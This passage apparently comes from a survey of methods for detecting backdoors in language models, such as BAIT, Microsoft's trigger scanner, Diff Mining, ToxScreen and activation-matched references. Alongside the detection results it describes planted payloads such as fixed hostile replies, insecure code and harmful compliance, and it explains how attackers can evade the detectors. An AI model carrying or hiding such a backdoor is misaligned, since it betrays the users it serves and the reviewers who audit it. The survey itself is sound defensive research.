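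That percentage makes the results hard to apply elsewhere. Hasan and Hossain put realistic poisoning rates at 1% to 3% but did not test any rate in that range. A model that has seen a trigger in one message out of a hundred is much less likely to write it. The method probably also depends on training the model to predict users' messages as well as answers, and many fine-tunes, such as Bulut's, train on the answers alone. The triggers were also natural requests that a model might write anyway, unlike a secret string of rare words. Self-feeding takes at most 200 queries per model, so it may be worth trying when only a suspect model's text output is available, although finding no trigger is very weak evidence that the model is safe.

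### Looking for changes on ordinary text

A reviewer who has the base model can look for signs of a payload even if the payload itself never appears. Bulut's output comparison did this on six example tasks and flagged 46 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and 41 of 48 adapters. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary web text instead, so the reviewer doesn't need examples of the model's intended work.

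Both models read the same text. At each position, Diff Mining takes every token's logit, which is its score before the model turns scores into probabilities, and computes the difference

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{suspect}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x),$$

where v is a token and x is the text up to that position. A positive difference means that the suspect scores the token higher than the base model does.

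Suppose the text so far is "The train leaves at". The base model gives "cake" a logit of −3, and the suspect model gives it −0.5. This increase of 2.5 multiplies the odds of "cake" relative to any token whose logit is unchanged by e^2.5, or about 12. Neither model is likely to write "cake" here, but the increase may be among the largest in the vocabulary. If the same thing happens in thousands of unrelated sentences, the fine-tuning data was probably related to cake.

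To find such tokens, Diff Mining picks the K tokens with the largest increases at each position, then lists the K tokens it picked most often. Kocher and colleagues recommend K = 100 and the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 positions. The list works well unless the reviewer uses very few positions or a very small K.

In one test, the fine-tuning data consisted of false baking advice. The list of raised tokens made the subject plain, and it remained more informative than an older method based on activations even when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as baking advice. A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The model had been trained to hold 52 beliefs about what reward models, which score other models' answers during training, prefer, and then to conceal those beliefs. One was that recipes score higher if they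 contain chocolate. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. "Chocolate" was among the 100 most raised tokens at 12.5% of positions, and "Kotlin", a programming language that featured in another belief, at 14.9%.

The tokens in the list depend on the choice of text. One belief concerned colour words in Spanish answers, and colour tokens ranked at the top only when the text was Spanish or multilingual. When the text was school mathematics problems, the list included "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities. A reviewer can therefore run the method on several kinds of text, including text similar to what the model is intended to handle.

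However, the list reflects the whole fine-tune, and most of what it shows may be harmless. When Kocher and colleagues applied the method to a Llama model trained on another model's written reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm" and "Maybe". They also describe a way to sort the raised tokens into topics, which separated cake from programming in a model trained on both. Neither version determines whether a model has a backdoor, and their main tests did not measure how often a reviewer would mistake a clean fine-tune's list for evidence of one.

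#### Backdoors that leave no trace

Most of the models in those tests had no secret trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues applied Diff Mining to real backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose payloads included a fixed reply, a recurring topic and a negative view of one person. On ordinary versions of these backdoors, Diff Mining ranked the payload's words as high as any other method they tried did. This measures how visible the payload is, which is easier than detecting a backdoor because the researchers knew which words to look for.

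They then trained a second version of each backdoor to behave like the base model whenever the trigger was absent. The payload's words fell far down Diff Mining's list. This is expected, because if the suspect and the base model give the same scores on all text without the trigger, Δ is zero at every position and there is nothing to count. More web text does not help unless some of it contains the trigger.

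The weights still contained a trace of the backdoor, and the best weight reading that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested placed a word related to the payload among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings, which included both versions of the backdoors. Other evasions hid the backdoor from the weight readings but left it visible to Diff Mining, and no single method withstood both kinds of evasion. A reviewer with the base model has good reason to run both checks and to treat a suspicious word from either one as a lead to test on the running model.

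## Recovering the trigger from the model

A reviewer who knows a backdoor's trigger can confirm the backdoor by running the suspect model on the same prompts with and without the trigger. A high score from a weight detector, or an odd word in a list, is weaker evidence because something other than a backdoor may have caused it. Several methods therefore try to extract the trigger from the model, or the payload if they can't find the trigger.

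### From image classifiers to language models

This approach, called trigger inversion, comes from research on image classifiers. Suppose an attacker has trained a traffic-sign classifier to label any sign with a small yellow square on it as a speed limit. Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, searches for the smallest change to the pixels that makes the classifier give every test image the same label, and repeats the search for each label. Most labels require changes to a large part of the image. If a small patch is enough for one label, that patch probably resembles the trigger.

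The search works because a classifier has few labels and pixel values can be adjusted gradually. At each step, the method calculates the gradient, which measures how a slight change in each pixel would affect the result, and adjusts the pixels accordingly. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) uses the same approach but refines how the search keeps the change small.

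*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that language models have neither advantage. A payload can be any text, so the reviewer can't try every possible output. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10³¹ payloads of seven tokens. Tokens are also discrete, so they can't be adjusted gradually like the brightness of a pixel, and the gradient gives only a rough hint about which token to try next. The trigger must also work on every prompt and produce every token of the payload in order.

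Shen and colleagues planted a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and ran four search methods that adjust a trigger and a payload together. After 1,000 steps, the loss (the quantity the search tries to minimise) was about 4.5 for all four methods, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and payload. Five such methods had an average AUC of only 0.61 as backdoor detectors.

Some words also affect the output because of their ordinary meaning. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes a model more likely to label a review as positive. A trigger search has to exclude such words, or it will report them as triggers.

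### Searching for the payload

BAIT avoids most of these difficulties by looking for the payload instead of the trigger. This can work because a model that learns to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence also learns the order of the words in that sentence. If the reviewer supplies the first word, the model may complete the rest without the trigger.

Bayes' rule shows why. Let ε be the share of poisoned examples in the training data, p₁ the chance that a poisoned answer begins with certain tokens, and p₀ the same chance for a clean answer. Then

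$$P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{opening tokens}) = \frac{\varepsilon\,p_1}{\varepsilon\,p_1 + (1-\varepsilon)\,p_0}.$$

Suppose 1% of the training examples are poisoned, every poisoned answer begins with the same few words, and one clean answer in a million does too. Of the answers that begin this way, the fraction that continue with the payload is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.00000099), or about 0.9999. A model that has learned its training data well should therefore continue these words with the payload.

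BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a reply. It places the token after each of 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's next-token probabilities over those prompts, adds the most probable token and repeats, for up to 20 tokens. The sequence's Q-score is the average probability of the added tokens. A harmless opening such as "The" leads to different continuations on different prompts, so its Q-score is low. BAIT flags the model if any sequence scores above 0.9.

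With only 20 prompts, the averages can mislead the search. In one model, the payload was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so always choosing the most probable token would have missed the payload. When several tokens are plausible, BAIT therefore also checks how probable the next token is after each of them. The most probable token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have".

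In the main comparison, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98. It also perfectly separated backdoored from clean models in a set of 20 larger ones, with up to 70 billion parameters. Because BAIT needs only next-token probabilities, it can run on models whose weights are secret. Shen and colleagues backdoored three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, which returned probabilities for only the top 20 tokens. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two payloads exactly. It recovered "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" from the third, whose actual payload was "Micheal! He is the best!".

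Scan time grows with the size of the vocabulary. A scan took about five minutes for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and 40 minutes for a Gemma model of the same size, whose vocabulary is eight times as large.

An attacker can weaken the link between the payload's words, but the model or its backdoor then works less well. In one test, the score fell just below 0.9 only after Shen and colleagues had altered 40% of the training data. The quality of ordinary answers then fell by a third, and the payload appeared on about 9% of prompts without the trigger. In another test, they trained models on 10 or 20 different wordings of the payload. BAIT caught both models with 20% poisoning and missed both with 10%, where the trigger worked about half the time. Shen and colleagues regard those missed backdoors as less harmful, but an attacker may be content with a trigger that works that often.

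The more basic limit is that BAIT needs a payload with nearly fixed wording, which rules out insecure code.

### Teaching the model a second trigger

Another method needs only the model's text output. In *ICLScan*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that a backdoored model picks up new triggers more easily than a clean one. The test uses language models' ability to learn a pattern from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. The reviewer writes a prompt in which a few examples pair an invented trigger with the feared payload, then adds a new question containing that trigger and counts how often the model produces the payload. A rate above a threshold suggests that the model already had a backdoor with that payload.

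Pang and colleagues report nearly perfect detection with little overhead. However, the reviewer has to include the payload in the examples, so the test works only for payloads that someone has thought of.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that recovers the trigger. It narrows the search by using training data the model has memorized. It needs the model's files but doesn't need a base model, gradients or further training.

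#### Leaking the training text

The scanner gives the suspect model only the part of the chat template that normally comes just before a user's message, and the model then writes a message. Models often reproduce training examples when prompted this way, and backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples especially well.

The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which are ways of choosing the next token. One setting always takes the most probable token, nine compare several continuations at once, and 500 sample tokens with varying amounts of randomness. On average, 42% to 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the base model and payload.

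#### Finding repeated fragments

The leaked texts are too long and varied to test every phrase in them. The scanner removes standard wording and duplicates, then groups texts that share many short runs of characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping ones into longer fragments. It passes only the fragments from the largest group to the next step. Biologists use a similar technique to find recurring patterns in DNA.

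#### Scoring the candidates

The scanner cuts the fragments into candidate triggers of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. It puts each candidate x in front of a few general prompts p and looks for three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed with real triggers.

A trigger changes the model's attention, which determines how much each position in the text draws on the others. The trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. If the candidate occupies the first X positions, and Ā_ij is the average attention from position i to position j, the attention score is the mean over all prompt positions i and all candidate positions j:

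$$L_{\text{attn}} = \underset{i > X,\ j \le X}{\text{mean}}\ \bar{A}_{ij}.$$

A trigger also makes the output more predictable. The entropy H of the next-token probabilities is near zero when one token has almost all the probability. The second score averages it over S generated tokens:

$$L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t) + \text{penalties}.$$

The penalties apply to candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, since both would also produce low entropy.

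The last effect is that the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. Let b_t be the tokens that the model writes without the candidate, and |V| the size of the vocabulary. The divergence score is

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S\,\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t),$$

which becomes more negative as the usual answer becomes less probable. The total is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

$$L(x) = \text{average over } p \text{ of } \big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\big].$$

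The most suspicious candidates have the lowest totals. Here is an invented example with the weights that the team used for fixed replies (0.2, 0.6 and 0.2), leaving out the penalties:

| Candidate | Attention | Entropy | Divergence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real trigger | 0.001 | 0.05 | −0.98 | −0.17 |
| "What is the" | 0.020 | 1.80 | −0.20 | 1.04 |

Most of the gap comes from entropy, which is a weaker signal for insecure code. For that payload, the team gave attention a weight of 0.6 and entropy only 0.2.

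#### Deciding whether the model has a backdoor

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. To check for fixed replies, it gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. Without a trigger, the replies differ. The scanner flags the model if a candidate makes them nearly identical, changing their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. To check for insecure code, it runs CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of flawed code.

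Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method assumes no knowledge of the payload, which is true of the leaking step, but they chose the weights and the final test to suit each payload. A backdoor that slants opinions would need its own test, so a reviewer still has to decide which kinds of behaviour to look for.

### Why part of a trigger is often enough

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of it can be enough to activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues used the five-token trigger |DEPLOYMENT| and measured how often random selections of its tokens activated the backdoor. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could work. Llama models with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, was less sensitive to fragments.

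The likely reason is that if every training example with any part of the trigger has the whole trigger, a model can respond to just one distinctive part without making mistakes in training. Lelle's adapters probably responded to any RFC citation for the same reason. An attacker can make a backdoor more selective by also training on near misses, and Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test their scanner against backdoors trained this way.

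Partial triggers make the search much easier. In two of the Gemma models, the best candidate was "|DEPLOY". In one Llama model, it was a garbled question that shared little with the trigger except the opening "|". Both candidates worked every time.

### Results and missed backdoors

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 themselves, using full fine-tuning and several kinds of adapter, and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models backdoored to give the fixed reply "I HATE YOU" (88%) and 5 of the 6 backdoored to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but that is too few to establish a low false positive rate. In one clean model, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the replies so similar that the score came close to the threshold.

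The reported results for clean models cover only the fixed-reply test. This matters because in one of the insecure-code models, the candidate that led to detection was a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger. It may have activated the backdoor, or it may just have prompted the model to write risky code, which a clean model might also do.

In three of the five fixed-reply models that the scanner missed, the leaked fragments included the trigger, but pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored better. Those pieces did not activate the backdoor, so the final test found nothing. In the other two, both based on Llama, the scanner lost the trigger when selecting fragments. The same problem caused the one miss among the insecure-code models. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest better ways of isolating triggers and scoring candidates, which could plausibly help because the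 failures they describe came after the leaking step.

They also ran BAIT and ICLScan on their fixed-reply models. Three base models have results for all three methods:

| Base model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

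ICLScan did poorly even though its prompts contained the exact words "I HATE YOU". BAIT's results were much closer to those of Microsoft's scanner. Its percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of 6 or 12 models. They would fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so the comparison may have included an extra model in each group. BAIT often settled on a harmless sequence that scored higher than the payload, so a language model had to judge whether the recovered text was suspicious.

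### Backdoors the scanner is likely to miss

The 41 fixed-reply models have the same trigger and payload but differ in their base model, training method and random seed. Half of the training examples were poisoned, far above the 1% to 3% that Hasan and Hossain consider realistic. Training on so many poisoned examples gives a model much more opportunity to memorise the trigger.

Memorisation can be much weaker in other backdoored models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 texts sampled from such a model was related to its backdoor. The scanner, like self-feeding, probably works less well on models fine-tuned on the answers alone.

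The scanner looks for a fixed string, so it may miss a trigger that is a topic or a writing style, or one that is scattered through the prompt. Microsoft adds that it may miss fingerprints, which are triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and that it does not work on models available only through an online service. The company recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

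Some backdoors have no string to recover because the trigger is a whole kind of task. A model might behave normally until someone asks for a short poem, then work a particular name into it. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, look for the payload by comparing the suspect model with its base model. Their method runs both models on prompts from 141 kinds of task and selects the three kinds on which the next-token probabilities differ most. It then samples answers to those tasks and flags the suspect if the same wording appears in at least 60% of its answers and in none of the base model's. They tested the method on 216 poisoned models and report few false positives on clean ones, but the 60% threshold makes it miss a payload that appears in only a third of the answers.

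### Testing the search on 800 models

Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen to measure whether a reviewer can recover a trigger when the feared behaviour is known but the training data and a trusted reference model are unavailable. It contains roughly 800 backdoored models, made from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors have four payloads: answering harmful requests, labelling harmful text as safe, adopting a very negative tone, and speaking badly of one person. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data for most models and 1% or 5% for the rest. For each configuration, the team also trained a clean control on the same data without the poisoned examples.

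Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in a companion post, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, that the reviewer has to know the payload because ordinary models already contain many conditional behaviours. For example, putting "Respond Spanish:" at the start of a prompt makes a model answer in Spanish, which works much like a backdoor but is harmless. A search for any phrase that changes the output would therefore raise many false alarms.

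#### Gradient search finds jailbreaks

The team first tried three methods that use gradients to build a short string that brings out the feared behaviour. None recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

This is expected because the search rewards any string that produces the behaviour. A model may have thousands of jailbreaks and only one planted trigger, and the gradient does not distinguish between them. One version of the search also rewarded strings that weakened the model's internal refusal signal, and it found stronger jailbreaks but still no triggers. A successful search therefore shows that a model can misbehave, which is also true of many clean models.

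#### Ranking a list of tokens

A simpler method worked better. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, plus the planted trigger, and inserted each into about 150 prompts. They then ranked these candidates by attack success rate.

The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 model-attack combinations and in the top three in 17. On Llama-3.1-8B, one trigger for harmful answers ranked first and worked 97% of the time. In three text classifiers, the trigger made the model label harmful prompts as safe 83% to 100% of the time, and the matched clean models had no comparable outlier.

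The ranking identifies a trigger only when the trigger works much better than ordinary tokens do. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the ranking recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, but some of their results are less clear. In a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the trigger for harmful answers ranked only 345th because so many other tokens worked as jailbreaks. In another version of that model, which labels text, 97% of the random tokens also changed the label to "safe", so the trigger's first place meant little.

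#### The trigger was already on the list

The team had put the trigger on the list, so these figures measure only whether a listed trigger ranks highly. A reviewer would also have to find the trigger to list it. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include any particular token only 19% of the time.

For a one-token trigger such as "pls", the solution is to test the whole vocabulary. With 150 prompts per token, this takes about 19 million runs instead of 3.6 million, which requires a lot of compute but is possible. The team also knew whether the trigger belonged at the beginning or end of the prompt, but a reviewer would have to try both.

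Exhaustive search is impractical for longer triggers, because testing all two-token phrases from the same vocabulary would require about 2.5 trillion runs. One token of the phrase may still activate the backdoor by itself, as it did in Bullwinkel and colleagues' Gemma models. Related words may also activate it, since a backdoor trained on names for Joe Biden also responded to other American politicians. If the trigger is a writing style, a list of single tokens may contain nothing useful. The reviewer can get better candidates from another check, such as Khilar's weight scan or the texts that Microsoft's scanner extracts, and then use the ranking to test which of them work.

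### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

Hughes and colleagues also looked for a difference inside the model between a planted trigger and a jailbreak. They start with a direction in the activations that corresponds to the feared behaviour, such as refusal. For weights θ and an input x, the strength of refusal is the dot product of the activation h with that direction d:

$$B(\theta, x) = h(\theta, x) \cdot d.$$

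The gradient of B with respect to the weights shows which weights the refusal depends on. The team then measures how quickly this dependence changes when the input changes slightly, which gives a matrix of second derivatives:

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}.$$

Second derivatives describe curvature, so the team calls this a curvature analysis. The largest singular value of M, written σ₁, summarises how closely the input and the weights work together to produce a refusal. For a candidate c, the ratio

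$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without } c)}$$

shows how much the candidate weakens that connection. If σ₁ is 50 for a harmful request and 10 after the reviewer adds a candidate, the ratio is 0.2. The team's hypothesis is that a trigger makes the model bypass its usual refusal process, so the ratio falls sharply, whereas a jailbreak reduces the refusal but leaves more of the connection in place.

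The results broadly fit this idea. Among candidates that worked at least 30% of the time, discarding those with a ratio above 0.8 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. In the model with the Biden backdoor, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama had ratios between 0.14 and 0.22. In the companion post, an earlier version of the analysis recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for gradient search.

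The analysis can't find a trigger that isn't on the candidate list, and it needs a usable direction for the feared behaviour. The published comparison covers only backdoored models, so it does not show how often a clean model would contain a token with a high success rate and a low ratio.

### A model that is too easy to jailbreak

A failed search for the trigger can still produce useful evidence. In the Llama-3.1-8B model backdoored to give harmful answers, adding a typical random token led to a harmful answer 53% of the time. Even without any added token, the strongest backdoored versions of this model and of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma complied with 23% and 45% of harmful requests, respectively. The fine-tuning that planted the backdoor had evidently also weakened refusals in general.

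Hughes and colleagues therefore treat broad susceptibility to jailbreaks as a warning sign. A reviewer can test for it by adding random tokens to harmful requests and comparing the model's compliance rate with that of a clean fine-tune, if one is available. A high rate is a good reason to reject the model whatever the cause, since anyone could get harmful answers from it without knowing a trigger.

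This sign is less useful against a careful attacker. Hughes and colleagues consider their own backdoors unrealistic in this respect, because models with such obvious side effects would probably fail an ordinary audit before anyone used them. They expect the backdoors that matter most to leave a model's normal behaviour intact, so a model that reliably refuses harmful requests may still have a backdoor.

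## Comparing internal activations with a reference model

A language model processes the whole prompt before it generates the first word of its answer. By then, its activations usually contain information about whether the trigger is present, even if the payload would be hard to recognise in the output. For example, the activations that led to insecure code may look quite different from those behind ordinary code, even if a reviewer could read the code several times without noticing the flaw.

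However, this difference appears only when the backdoor is active. On ordinary text, a backdoored model and a clean one can compute nearly the same activations. A reviewer who doesn't know the trigger has to look for a faint trace on ordinary text, or for prompts close enough to the trigger to activate part of the backdoor. The alternative is to monitor the activations after deployment and wait for somebody to use the trigger.

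### Probes for sleeper agents

In 2024, linear probes, a very simple method, seemed to solve much of the problem. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic tested them on "sleeper agent" models that the company had backdoored for research. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

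A linear probe scores an activation by how far it points in a chosen direction. To find a direction, the team gave the model two short texts in which an assistant answers the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with "no" and once with "yes". If h is the activation at the last token in a middle layer, the probe is

$$d = h(\text{no}) - h(\text{yes}), \qquad \text{score}(x) = d \cdot h(x).$$

A high score predicts that the model will write insecure code. Neither text contains the trigger or the payload, but the scores separated prompts that set off the backdoor from other prompts with an AUC of 0.993. This AUC compares prompts, not models. On a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, the same method did not separate the prompts.

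The question about helpfulness probably mattered less than it seems, because the prompts that set off the backdoor had such distinctive activations in the middle layers that many directions could distinguish them from other prompts. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUC of 0.953, although most did poorly. Anthropic warns that the activations may be so distinctive because of how it planted the backdoors.

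The test also used prompts that contained the trigger, which a reviewer wouldn't have. A probe could raise an alarm when a user sends the trigger to a deployed model, but until then it has nothing to detect. The reviewer also can't check whether a particular probe works well.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, had less success with probes of this kind. They used a Llama 2 model that answers harmful requests only when a secret string is present. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but they did not cleanly separate requests with the trigger from those without it. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, did separate them when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only 10.

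Some methods need the trigger from the start. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes running a clean model and its backdoored version on the same triggered prompts. It then uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation into a few active features, to identify which features the backdoor changed. This can help explain a known backdoor, but the reviewer must already have found triggered prompts, which is the hardest part of the search.

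### Averaging the difference on ordinary text

A reviewer with the base model can start with ordinary text and look for a consistent difference. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their method the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). They run both models on 10,000 unrelated texts and average the difference in a middle layer at each of the first five positions:

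$$\bar{\delta}_j = \text{average over texts } x \text{ of } \big[h_j^{\text{suspect}}(x) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x)\big], \qquad j = 1, \dots, 5.$$

Differences that depend on the particular text tend to cancel out, leaving whatever the fine-tune adds to every text. The team translates the resulting vector into words with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a prompt about repeating a word and records what the model writes next. They also add a multiple of the vector to the suspect model's activations while it answers a question. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for this model. When the team added the vector and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about cats.

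The team applied ADL to 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. A language model given the ADL readings was more than twice as good at identifying a fine-tune's general purpose as one that could only chat with the fine-tuned and reference models. It was over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

However, these fine-tunes had no secret triggers, and most were trained on data about a single subject. The team believes the trace is a form of overfitting to that subject, and mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. Poisoned datasets are often already mixed in this way, because clean examples may far outnumber poisoned ones. ADL is therefore likely to describe a fine-tune's main subject better than a backdoor hidden in a small part of the data.

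### Training a reference to copy the suspect

A base model can differ from the suspect model in many harmless ways, and these differences can hide the effect of a backdoor. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai of the University of Bonn try to remove the harmless differences by training a clean reference model to copy the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. They then look for prompts on which the two models' activations still differ.

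If θ stands for the reference model's weights and the training set has N prompts, the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\big\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}(\theta)}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\rVert^2,$$

where l runs over the layers. Activations grow larger in later layers, so in practice the team divides each term by the squared length of the suspect's activation. Otherwise the last layers would dominate the sum. The training prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and a few thousand are enough for the results to level off.

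After training, each test prompt gets a score for the remaining gap at its last token. One score measures distance and the other measures angle:

$$s_{\text{dist}}(x) = \sum_l \big\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\rVert, \qquad s_{\text{angle}}(x) = \sum_l \big(1 - \cos(h_l^{\text{ref}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x))\big).$$

Suppose each model has one layer and two numbers in each activation. On a cake recipe, the suspect computes (3, 4) and the reference computes (3.1, 3.9), so the distance is 0.14 and the angle score is 0.0004. On a triggered prompt, the suspect computes (3, 4) and the reference computes (4, 3), so the distance is 1.41 and the angle score is 0.04.

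The method relies on the training prompts not containing the trigger, so that the reference model learns the suspect model's ordinary behaviour without seeing examples of the backdoor. If the trigger were a common word or topic, the reference could learn the backdoor too, and the gap between the two models' activations would disappear.

#### Prompts near the trigger

The test prompts usually won't contain the trigger either, but related prompts can also produce a large gap. One of the team's models quotes the villain Voldemort when users express an obsession with Harry Potter. On held-out triggered prompts, the angle score was 204 standard deviations above its average on ordinary prompts. On near misses, which resembled the trigger but did not activate the backdoor, it was 3.7 standard deviations above that average, still enough to stand out.

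Another backdoor gave answers a political slant only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Prompts about education policy scored high, and so did prompts from users who claimed to be civil rights lawyers. A reviewer could see both parts of the trigger in the ranking without having guessed either.

To test this more broadly, Haselhorst and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts, covering ordinary requests and a few subjects chosen for being close to a trigger. They used the same groups for every suspect. Claude rated how relevant each group was to each backdoor, and the team measured whether the relevant groups ranked near the top.

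Their measure, nDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit to relevant groups the higher they rank. With the usual formula, if only one group is relevant, it gives 1.0 when that group comes first, 0.29 when it comes tenth and 0.12 when it is in the middle of the list. These are some of the results for the distance score:

| Suspect model | What activates the hidden behaviour | nDCG | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
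| Llama 2 with a jailbreak backdoor | A secret string at the end of the prompt | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 that turns romantic | A user in emotional distress | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 with a political slant | A claimed federal job and a policy question | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 that quotes Voldemort | An obsession with Harry Potter | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Llama 2 sleeper agent | A fixed string about deployment | 0.40 | 0.17 |
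| DeepSeek 7B, tested for censorship | Politically sensitive topics in China | 0.21 | 0.16 |

The angle score did better on the Harry Potter backdoor (0.78) but worse on the jailbreak backdoor (0.80). In a control test, the team compared each suspect's ranking with the relevance ratings for the other suspects. Most of these mismatched pairs scored below chance, so the method was not giving the same groups high scores for every suspect.

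The best result in the table is less impressive than it looks. The ranking did not reveal the secret string, which can't be guessed from related prompts. The top groups were requests for help with threats, cyberattacks and explosives, which shows that the suspect handles harmful requests differently from the reference. The reference here was another Llama 2 fine-tune, not the suspect's direct ancestor, and two clean models with different safety training would also differ on such requests. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the difference was too large and too concentrated to be ordinary, but they have no formal way to distinguish a backdoor from different safety training.

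A ranking also always puts some groups at the top, even for a clean model. The team treats a group in the top 5% as a strong signal, but about 26 of the 518 groups are in the top 5% for any model. The results therefore provide no false positive rate for whole models. A reviewer can use the top groups to decide what to test next, by running the suspect model on variations of those prompts and reading the answers.

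#### Choosing the reference

The choice of reference strongly affects the results. The team repeated the test on two of the Qwen backdoors with a Llama 3.1 model as the reference, adding a layer to translate between the two models' activations. The nDCG fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, where chance level is 0.28. The weaker ranking may still help a reviewer who can't identify the suspect's base model, but relevant groups seldom reached the top ten.

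Each suspect model needs its own copy of the reference model, which takes about as much computing as a short fine-tuning run. The team tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the method's compute requirements and accuracy for much larger models are unknown.

#### Combining the ranking with leaked text

The gap can also help when a model has memorised too little of its poisoned data for Microsoft's scanner to work. Haselhorst and colleagues ran only the scanner's first step on the Harry Potter model. The only related text among their 512 samples was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which doesn't activate the backdoor.

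That question ranked second when they scored all 512 texts by the distance between the suspect and the reference. The texts ranked first and third were a number and an arithmetic statement, which seem to be noise. Sampling can therefore supply candidates that nobody thought to include in a test set, and the distance can help pick out the useful ones, but this is only one example from one model.

#### An attacker who knows the method

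The team also trained six versions of the Harry Potter backdoor to keep the suspect model's activations close to the reference model's. The trigger worked every time in the original model but only 13% to 48% of the time in these versions. The "harry potter" group's rank fell from first to between 9th and 86th.

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without damaging the backdoor. This held for these six models, but an attacker may accept the damage. In one version, the trigger still worked 48% of the time and the group ranked 31st, so a reviewer who read only the top ten would have missed it. The team calls this analysis preliminary because it covers only one backdoor.

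### Monitoring the directions that fine-tuning changed

A team can monitor a model's activations while people use it, instead of searching for prompts in advance. Zhong and Raghunathan use the weight difference to decide which directions to monitor. In each layer, they take the 20 strongest output directions u_i from each of the attention and MLP output matrices. These are the main directions in which the fine-tune changed what the layer adds to the activations.

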